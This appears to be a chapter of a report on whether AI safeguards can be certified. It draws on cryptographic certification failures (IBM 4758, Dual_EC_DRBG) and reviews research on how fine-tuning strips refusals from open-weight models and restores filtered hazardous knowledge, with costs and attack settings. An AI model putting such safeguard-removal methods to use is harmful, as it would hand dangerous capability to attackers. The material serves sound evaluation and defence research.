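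### The IBM 4758: software outside the boundary

The IBM 4758 was a card costing about $4,000 that banks installed in their computers to protect keys, including those used to calculate customers' PINs. It was the first device of its type to reach Level 4 of FIPS 140-1, a predecessor of today's standard. A thief trying to open it would have had to get past a protective membrane, a solid filling, and temperature and X-ray sensors.

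In November 2001, researchers at the University of Cambridge announced that they could extract keys from the IBM 4758 card without opening it. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001) describes a weakness in the Common Cryptographic Architecture, or CCA, the banking software that ran on the card. One dishonest insider with access to the card and the right permission could make it export its most sensitive keys, which the CCA was supposed to prevent any single employee from obtaining.

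CMVP had certified the card's hardware and built-in software at Level 4 and its operating system at Level 3, but nobody had evaluated the CCA, the banking software that IBM supplied free with the card. The University of Cambridge researchers therefore did not claim to have broken the certification. They asked what assurance it could give a bank if it left out the software through which the bank used the card.

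IBM (2000) had disclosed this limit in the card's public security policy. The certification covered the hardware and the software that starts and configures it, and developers who added their own programs would need to have those evaluated too. After the attack, IBM correctly said that the certification was unaffected. The University of Cambridge team agreed, but objected that IBM's marketing of the Level 4 certificate obscured the fact that the CCA had not been evaluated. In their view, only "a very knowledgable purchaser" would have understood what the certificate covered.

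IBM also argued that the attack was not feasible in practice, because a well-run bank would not let an insider run programs of their choice on such a system. Common Criteria evaluators make similar assumptions about guards and locked rooms. But the CCA's rules against a single employee obtaining keys were meant to guard against a dishonest insider, and they add little if the bank has to rely on its other controls to stop that person.

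*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces warnings of this danger back to the Ware Report, a 1970 study of computer security for the US Department of Defense. The report warned against adding uncertified parts to a system with sensitive information, because tests might not be able to establish that the boundary between certified and uncertified parts would hold. It also proposed certifying each installation separately, with inspectors examining the equipment in place and the procedures and staff around it, whereas FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certify only the design.

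IBM released a repaired CCA on 5 February 2002. It divided the relevant duties between employees, which the University of Cambridge team judged enough to stop any single person from tampering with the keys. The new version also corrected unrelated programming errors, which the researchers presumed IBM had found while examining the software more closely after the publicity. Arnold (2002), an IBM employee, wrote to a security mailing list that nobody had reported a real attack by this method.

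The certified part of the card had worked as intended. The researchers had not defeated its casing or sensors, and IBM could securely load the repaired software onto cards that banks already owned. The certificate was accurate about the hardware, so a bank could rely on the card for protection against burglars.

Later practice has only partly closed the gap. According to Murdoch and colleagues, Visa and MasterCard run certification schemes that include some checks on installed systems, but they keep the results private. Under FIPS 140-3, the manufacturer still draws the boundary. Common Criteria gives manufacturers similar freedom, as Janovsky and colleagues illustrate with a certified network camera. Its evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the evaluators probably never tested the network connection. Publishing the boundary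 is a partial remedy because it helps only the buyers who read it.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: a flaw in the standard

A laboratory can also test a module correctly against a bad requirement. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved methods of generating the random numbers that modules use to make keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States and also helps to protect the government's own. Dual_EC_DRBG was much slower than the other three methods, and cryptographers had already found that its output deviated slightly from true randomness.

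The method relied on constants printed in the standard, with no explanation of how they were chosen. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a matching secret number. Anyone with that number could see a small amount of the generator's output, predict the rest, and work out any keys made from that output. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of keeping such a number. NIST left the method in the standard until 2015.

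Certification gave no protection, because using this generator was one way to meet the requirements. The standard allowed manufacturers to create their own constants, which would have made any secret number useless. But the OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used cryptographic library, was told that a module had to use the printed constants to be certified under FIPS 140-2. Manufacturers could avoid the suspect constants only by leaving the generator out of their certified modules.

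In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and pointed to the 2006 standard. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator.

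Nobody has published the secret number, so there is no public proof that the NSA has it. But an incident at Juniper Networks showed that the weakness was dangerous in practice. In 2015 the company discovered unauthorised code in its firewall software, and outside researchers found that somebody had replaced a constant in the firewalls' version of Dual_EC_DRBG. Whoever chose the replacement could have decrypted traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect.

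In December 2013, the OpenSSL project disclosed that a programming error had made the Dual_EC_DRBG generator in its certified module unusable. The module had passed the required tests, and no user had noticed the error. The tests had confirmed that the generator gave the expected outputs under test conditions, but not that it worked in normal use.

NIST dropped the method from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015. An outside committee that reviewed the affair in 2014 recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice independently. In 2016 NIST published a formal process for developing cryptographic standards that committed it to openness and public review.

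Public review can catch a flaw before an algorithm becomes a standard. In NIST's competition for algorithms that can withstand quantum computers, a signature method called Rainbow had reached the final round when a researcher published a practical attack on it in 2022, and NIST did not standardise it. But public review only works if the authority acts on it. Shumow and Ferguson had also given their warning in public, just over a year after NIST published the standard they criticised.

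The affair did not discredit every certificate issued under the same rules. The other three generators did not share the weakness, so modules that used them were as secure as before. A common standard also made correction easier once NIST accepted the problem, because changing one document changed the requirements for every later module. But the same standard had allowed one bad decision to enter many products at once, each with a laboratory's confirmation that it followed the rules.

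### The same failures in a certified AI model

A failure like EUCLEAK would occur in AI if a laboratory tried the known ways of removing a model's safeguard, passed the model, and learned years later that a method nobody had tried removes it easily. If the model were open-weight, the developer could not repair the copies people had already downloaded, just as Yubico could not repair the keys it had sold. The IBM 4758's failure would recur if a certificate covered the servers that store a closed model's weights but not the online service through which customers could fine-tune away the model's safeguards. A failure like Dual_EC_DRBG could begin if an authority approved a faulty test for dangerous knowledge. Every laboratory could then run the test correctly and still certify models that have that knowledge.

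## Do safeguards inside a model survive attempts to remove them?

A laboratory can certify a lasting safeguard only if developers know how to build one. They have tried training models against simulated tampering, arranging the weights so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model, and leaving hazardous material out of the training data. Leaving material out has lasted longest in published tests, but in the models tested so far, someone with suitable data could undo it for less than $100 of computing.

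### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. A program makes a temporary copy of the model, attacks the copy with a short run of fine-tuning, and measures how safe the copy still is. It then adjusts the original model's weights so that the next attacked copy will be safer. In the main experiments, the program repeated this 750 times with varying attacks.

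A model that produced only noise would be perfectly safe, so the training must also preserve ordinary abilities. TAR's objective combines the two goals:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is a penalty that grows as the attacked model becomes less safe, and E means its average over the simulated attacks. L_retain penalizes loss of ability in the unattacked model. The two λ values set how much each penalty counts. Training searches for the weights that minimize the total.

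The choice of safety penalty mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried an earlier approach, which pushed the attacker's error as high as possible, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered. For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead makes the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about what comes next in a hazardous text. This held back the simulated attacks for their full length, which was only 64 steps.

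The team then tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They used up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, normally 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, so a score near 25% after the attacks means the safeguard held. RMU is an unlearning method with no special protection against tampering.

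| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before attacks | RMU, after | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Fine-tuning brought back most of what RMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had. TAR also lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

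TAR did less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the protection varied when an attack differed from those simulated in training. They expect that developers can patch such gaps, but this only works for gaps known before release.

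### Making harmful fine-tuning damage the model

Some cryptographic modules erase their keys when someone opens the case. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues proposed a loosely similar idea for AI, a model that people can fine-tune for harmless purposes but not for harmful ones. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) developed this into a method called SEAM, which trains the model so that any change that improves its harmful answers makes its other answers worse. An attacker who keeps fine-tuning should end up with a model that no longer refuses harmful requests but can't give useful answers.

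Other methods are designed to make the model less useful in different ways if someone removes its safeguards. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, and is intended to make undoing this behavior also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting copy to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message.

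A file of weights cannot detect an intruder as a module can, so the damage occurs only if the attacker's fine-tuning changes the weights in roughly the way the developer expected. An attacker who ruins a copy still has the original file.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined 15 defences, some that try to block harmful learning and others that try to make it destructive. They tested six of them, including SDD and CTRAP, on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They used one ordinary form of harmful fine-tuning and continued it for 3,375 steps, at three different settings. In all 72 runs on defended models, the model was more harmful at the end than at release.

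Harmfulness, which an automated judge scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.372 on average. On one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most aggressive setting left the six defended versions with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version, so the defences made almost no difference.

The promised damage to general ability was often small. When the researchers attacked the CTRAP version of the Zephyr model at that setting, its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its score on general tests fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. VAA, a defence that trains refusals to withstand small changes to the weights, did much better on Zephyr and kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But even before the attack, the VAA version scored only 0.425 on the general tests, against 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. On another model, Qwen3-8B, the VAA version's harmfulness rose to 0.241 by the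 end, but its general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker gained little.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, used a single set of harmful examples and did not test SEAM, so this work can't rule out that some self-destructive model would withstand attack. The results do show that a defence which survives a short attack may fail in a longer one, and the attacker chooses the length after the developer has published the weights.

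### TamperBench

Developers of defences have mostly tested their own work, each with different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same tests. The models had 0.6 to 8 billion weights and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR, and were tested using weights released by each defence's developers.

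They applied nine kinds of tampering. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, which an ordinary customer might do without harmful intent. Six were fine-tuning on harmful data, and the last altered the model's internal activity without changing its weights. For every attack on every model, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging one, for a total of 7,560 trials. The same kind of automated judge scored harmfulness, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

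A trial counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search could select models that comply with every request but have little general ability. For instance, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% when the program optimized for harmfulness alone.

All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. How a developer had trained a model was a poor predictor of how well it would resist tampering. In the Qwen3 family, the finished models generally ended up less harmful than the raw versions they came from, but in the Llama family they generally ended up more harmful.

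TAR reduced the worst case from 0.88 to about 0.76, so a developer who used it would still have a model that becomes harmful under attack. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, less than half of the undefended model's 0.45. Failure to give answers in the required format accounted for 0.08 of that loss, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. The loss is much larger than the one Tamirisa and colleagues reported, though they used a different test.

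A defence called CRL was more useful against accidental loss of safeguards than against deliberate attacks. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the CRL model had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Both models scored 0.85 after deliberate attacks. A certificate that covered only accidental loss might be easier to earn, and some buyers would want one because companies routinely fine-tune models on their own data.

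Hossain and colleagues also applied each of seven defences themselves to the same three models, using the settings its developers recommended. Four of the defences, including SDD, came within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and harmfulness after deliberate attacks still averaged at least 0.70. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

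Several of these defences were meant for weaker attackers, so the team also tried an attack limited to 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data. They first searched for the best settings for two of the defences, Booster and a version of TAR. With those settings, Booster lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, and the version of TAR lowered that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, Booster lowered it only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every score was 0.82 or higher.

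A low-level certificate could cover a result like Booster's on Qwen3-8B. This could be useful, for example, to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model through its own service and can limit how much they do. It would mean little for an open-weight model, because nobody can stop people who download the weights from fine-tuning for more than 64 steps.

The study's main limits are that it tested mostly small models and covered only safeguards that work by refusal, leaving out models that lack the dangerous knowledge. The team did try one or two attacks on larger models. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-weight models in their families under the same attack. A high score also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong.

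In the February 2026 version of their abstract, Hossain and colleagues named a method called Triplet as a leading defence. In the final abstract, they name no leading defence and conclude that current defences largely fail.

### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Casper and colleagues found a similar gap across the research literature. Developers of defences often report that their models resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack such models, the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many ordinary safeguards fail within dozens.

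The units account for some of this difference. One step usually processes several examples, so at eight examples per step, 4,000 examples take 500 steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the inventors' figures as thousands or tens of thousands of steps, which makes the gap look wider than it is. But 40,000 examples would take 5,000 steps at the same rate, so the larger claims still conflict with what outsiders found. Models with longer-lasting defences also tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency, as happened with TAR.

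The figure of several hundred steps applies to safeguards that developers add to a finished model, not to filtering the data before training.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered data. For the others, the team tried to remove text that could teach biology relevant to weapons.

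The researchers began with a list of specialist terms. A program flagged every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder version added a second check in the final phase, restoring flagged documents that a small language model classified as harmless. This lowered the share removed in that phase from about 9% to 5%. The second check accounted for most of the computing used for filtering, but took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

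The team measured the effect of filtering with public multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. They first had to clean up the questions, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. In a harder version, where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of performance on unrelated subjects.

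O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text.

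This is the best published result for durability in a language model, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the model's original training data. The models were also weaker than others of their size and had not been trained as chatbots. O'Brien and colleagues expect other attacks to work better than the ones they tried.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can prevent a model from learning a whole scientific field, but that it has done little against narrow specialist topics or general tendencies such as producing insults. One attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss had no useful effect. The reason is hard to determine because developers seldom disclose how much data they remove.

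### Why missing knowledge lasts longer, and how it returns

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but leaves most of its knowledge in the weights, so an attacker only has to reverse the change in behaviour. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, but RMU's scores after the attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggest that it also mostly hides knowledge. If a model never learned a subject, the attacker has to teach the model that subject, which takes more training and, above all, the right texts.

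O'Brien and colleagues think this also explains why filtering training data fails to prevent insults. A model can learn to be rude without precise facts, from almost any large collection of human writing, whereas detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents that a filter can find.

An attacker can restore the knowledge in two ways. The simpler is to supply it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the text, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both supplied the text and fine-tuned the model.

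How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can read it without the model's help. But experts are better than novices at finding and using documents, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models. If so, a model that lacks dangerous knowledge but has a search tool would still be less dangerous than one that has the knowledge. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

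The other way is to fine-tune the model on the missing material, which takes little computing. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, assuming the attacker already has the data. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the questions and texts they used, which cover harmless stand-in material in three fields, and they expect truly hazardous material to be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be. A certificate for a filtered model would thus depend largely on how hard the missing texts are to get, and that can change if someone publishes them after the certificate is issued.

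### Results from late 2026

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, published experiments on models that learn from protein sequences instead of human language. Developers of biological models already filter training data as a safeguard. Evo 2's developers left out many viral genomes, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

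Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions of other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every size, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may protect larger models somewhat better. The missing proteins came from a public database, so getting the data is also less of an obstacle for these models.

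A month later, in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reported a way to strengthen filtering. They removed medical documents from the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. At regular intervals during training, they used some of the removed documents to train the model to predict medical text badly. The table shows how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

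| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering and DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

This improvement with size is encouraging because most safeguards added after training do not show it. RMU, for example, stayed at about 1.4 times the resistance of filtering alone. The models lost little general ability, but they became worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

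The protection is still weak in absolute terms. The largest model was trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, so 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of its training. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their two largest models for longer, DETER's advantage on medical exam questions shrank until DETER did no better than a finer filter that hides individual medical words. These models are also tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the trend continues to models a thousand times larger.

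In the table, filtering alone lasted for only 0.1 million tokens, but in *Deep Ignorance* it lasted for up to 300 million. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study tested whether the safeguard had failed. A model can quickly learn to predict the wording of medical papers, but it takes longer to learn enough biology to answer hard questions. The number of tokens on a certificate would be meaningless unless the certificate also specified the test.

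### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried filtering on a far larger and more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reports that in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released, filtered version solved 81%. Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so more than four-fifths of the improvement since K3 remained after filtering.

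The effect is much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering reduced knowledge to chance level on the harder questions. Hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted its model to have. Casper and colleagues had listed this as an unsolved problem, because filtering may not be able to limit a dangerous ability that is so closely tied to a useful one.

The filtering moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, to behind it. V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks by Moonshot's count. This result fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do, but an attacker who finds the filtered model too weak can download the slightly stronger DeepSeek model.

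To cancel the effect of Moonshot's filter, fine-tuning would have to win back only 9.5 percentage points.

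## Could a laboratory test tamper resistance reliably?

How hard it is to recover those 9.5 points depends on the attacker's resources. A student with one rented graphics processor and a company with a million dollars' worth of computing would reach different answers, and both could be right. For a second laboratory to reproduce a result, the first has to state who the attacker is, which attacks it tried, how it measured harm, and how much general ability the tampered model had to keep.

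### What a test must fix

Attackers vary in money, data and skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four groups. Ordinary users do not modify the weights and rely on tools that others have published. Skilled developers fine-tune on a single machine with public software. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build software agents around it. Well-resourced actors have data, expertise and computing power comparable to a model developer's. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, produced the framework jointly.

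A laboratory could report a separate result for each group. But for an open-weight model, the results for weaker groups matter little because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can strip the safeguards and post the altered model for anyone to download.

The laboratory also needs a unit for the attacker's effort. Casper and colleagues list tokens, fine-tuning steps, computing power and human effort as competing measures. These measures are not interchangeable, since the number of examples in a fine-tuning step varies. Money is the easiest unit for a buyer to understand, but the price of computing changes from year to year.

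Access to data matters most when the developer has filtered hazardous texts out of the model's training data. A laboratory without those texts will find the model harder to retrain than an attacker who has them. But if the laboratory collects them, it must guard the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by testing with harmless substitutes, so it is somewhat uncertain how well their result applies to the hazardous subject.

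Resistance to fine-tuning does not always carry over to other kinds of tampering, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports for three small open-weight models. A certificate therefore has to name the kinds of tampering that the laboratory tried.

Measures of harm and general ability are best chosen together, because a model too damaged to answer anything is harmless but useless. Hossain and colleagues therefore discarded any tampered model that had lost more than a tenth of its general score. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead combine safety and capability in one score. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps and test it every 100. Safety is the share of hazardous-biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. They multiply the two at each check and, in effect, average the products over the run. A model that got 60% of the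 hazardous questions wrong and 60% of the general ones right at every check would score 0.36.

TAR, the defence that trains a model against simulated attacks, does well or badly depending on the measure. In this test, the TAR model averaged a high 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability, and its combined score was the lowest of the 11 models.

Even the 0.917 is suspect, because it means the model answered about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. The most likely explanation is that the model often failed to give a valid answer and the test scored those failures as safe.

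The top of the ranking is also hard to interpret. A small Qwen model without any special defence came second, perhaps because it knew little biology. A Llama model with a defence called LAT scored 0.321 against 0.316 for an undefended one, which Dahlgren and Muhamed present as an improvement. But each test had only 100 questions, so chance could move a score near 50% by about 10 points either way. The undefended model was also a later Llama version than the defended one. To certify a difference this small, a laboratory would need more questions and two models that differ only in the defence.

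### Small changes that reversed the results

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how such tests go wrong. Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and an older defence, RepNoise, which tries to turn a model's internal processing of harmful requests into noise. The inventors of both defences had published their models and stated which attacks the defences were meant to withstand, so Qi and colleagues could repeat those attacks on the same weights.

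The original RepNoise test always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues' first change was to shuffle the examples randomly and run each attack five times. At two of the three settings, in the worst of the five runs, the defended model ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one.

The results for TAR changed just as much. Of three attacks in the original study, two had failed completely and one had raised the model's score on hazardous-biology questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, all three scored above 60% at least once, close to the score of the model without TAR. The original figures were within the range of the new runs. TAR's inventors had reported their results correctly but had run too few attempts to see the highest scores.

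Attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' own fine-tuning programs with a widely used public one. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same written instructions and reach opposite verdicts because they used different software. A modest change to the training settings also made one attack on TAR succeed consistently. The researchers found that change by working out why TAR had stopped the earlier attempts, which a laboratory with a fixed list of attacks would have no reason to do.

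One reversal needed no fine-tuning. An early TAR model scored close to chance on hazardous-biology questions in the benchmark's bare format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual conversation format and had people or another AI model read the full answers, the score rose above 45%. A later version of TAR closed this gap but became too sensitive to harmless questions about biology.

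Averaging results across attacks can also hide a failure. The TAR results that Qi and colleagues examined were averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of the same method on the same data. A cheap and common form of fine-tuning largely broke the defence, but only two of the 28 attacks used it. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be 28%, which looks like near-perfect protection even though an attacker needs only one of the two that worked.

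Qi and colleagues also found that about 75% of the RepNoise test questions had appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. A laboratory would have to keep its test questions separate from both the training data and the attack data.

Their recommendations are practical enough to put into a test standard. A laboratory should repeat every attack with different random choices and report the worst outcome. It should use attack software that many people have checked, and either try a wide range of attack settings or narrow the claim. To check a claim of unlearning, it can fine-tune the model on unrelated material. If the missing knowledge comes back, it was only hidden. RepNoise failed a test of this kind after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

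This study covers only two defences, and Qi and colleagues accept that both may still make attacks harder in some cases. But the same errors could affect tests of other defences, and nearly all of them made the safeguard look stronger than it was. Researchers had seen the same pattern in older work on defences against inputs designed to fool image classifiers, where slightly modified attacks repeatedly defeated published defences.

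Developers can also train for a fixed test, and Casper and colleagues worry that weak tests will reward superficial safeguards. A laboratory should therefore run a standard set of attacks that others can repeat, then give skilled people time to attack the particular model however they like.

### A failed attack proves no minimum cost

If a laboratory removes a safeguard for $50, a buyer knows that removing it costs at most $50 for someone with the same data and skill. Later research can only lower that figure. If the laboratory spends $50,000 and fails, the buyer knows only that those attempts failed. A cheaper method may exist, or the same method may work on the next run, as it did for Qi and colleagues.

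Strictly speaking, ciphers have the same weakness. Nobody has proved that there is no fast attack on AES, the US government's standard cipher. But cryptographers have been attacking it in public since 1998, and the best published attack on the full cipher with 128-bit keys is less than ten times faster than trying every key. The time needed to search the keys is easy to calculate. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them, so a machine testing a billion billion per second would take about 5 trillion years on average to find the right one.

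An AI safeguard has no equivalent of a cipher's number of possible keys, which gives a first estimate of how much work an attack would take. It has also had a few years of scrutiny at most, much of it from its inventors. Everyone who attacks AES attacks the same algorithm, but each new AI model is a new target. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR's effect varied between the three models they tried it on, so even a long record of failed attacks on one model would be weak evidence about the next.

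Could a laboratory make up for this by trying many attacks? Suppose it chooses 360 attempts at random from some large collection of methods and settings, and all of them fail. (This is the number of trials that Hossain and colleagues ran on each model, though their program searched for damaging settings.) If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 360 fail is

$$(1-p)^{360}$$

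The chance of seeing no successes falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.83%. Any higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 0.83% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out rates up to 0.83%.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on success rate | Successes expected in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
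|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 360 | 0.83% | 8 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

Even if each attempt had only a 0.83% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would succeed about eight times, and the chance that all of them would fail would be roughly 1 in 4,000. Attackers can easily make 1,000 attempts between them on an open-weight model, and one success is enough because they can copy the result. To be reasonably confident that 1,000 attempts would all fail, the laboratory would need almost 60,000 consecutive failures in its own tests. At $50 per attempt, that would cost about $3 million for one model.

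This calculation also overstates the safeguard's resistance, because it assumes that the attacker picks at random too. A person choosing at random among the 28 attacks on TAR would have a 1 in 14 chance of picking the form of fine-tuning that largely broke it, but someone who had read the TAR paper, which reports that weakness, would start there. Attackers also learn from each failure and can invent methods outside the laboratory's collection, and the upper bound doesn't apply to those.

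The laboratory could still use the calculation for accidental damage, because companies that fine-tune a model on their own documents are not looking for settings that break its safeguards. If the laboratory sampled its trials from the kinds of fine-tuning that customers do, the upper bound would be a fair estimate of how often that fine-tuning damages the safeguards.

### Scoring attacks on a downloaded model

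Common Criteria evaluators score how much effort an attack takes instead of relying on a count of failures. Restricted access and secret design can together contribute up to 21 points on their scale for attack potential, and an open-weight release removes most of those points.

An attack that takes an expert less than a day and some specialised equipment scores 10 points, the bottom of the Enhanced-Basic band. Such an attack may be realistic even against the most durable safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so most of the attacker's time would go into finding a method and collecting data.

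The points for expertise can also change over time. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once a model can help with the engineering, tamper resistance is mostly a matter of making attacks harder. If AI assistance let a layman do the expert's part, the score in this example would fall from 10 to 4. Once somebody posts a copy with the safeguards removed, the next person only has to download it, which scores 0.

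A stolen closed model would score higher on the same scale, because the thief first has to steal it. But the extra points would measure how well the developer guarded the weights, not how durable the safeguards are.

### Certifying what a tampered model can do

A laboratory could instead assume that the safeguards will fail and test whether the model is dangerous without them. If a determined attacker can't make the model good enough at a hazardous task to be dangerous, how quickly its refusals can be removed matters less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires testing its dangerous capabilities under malicious fine-tuning.

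OpenAI ran the best-known example before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had expert staff, strong training software and perhaps several million dollars for computing. That budget is at least ten thousand times the cost of the runs that restored the missing knowledge in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models.

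The team first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they gave it access to a web browser and trained it further on specialist questions. For hacking, they used 264 challenges from security competitions.

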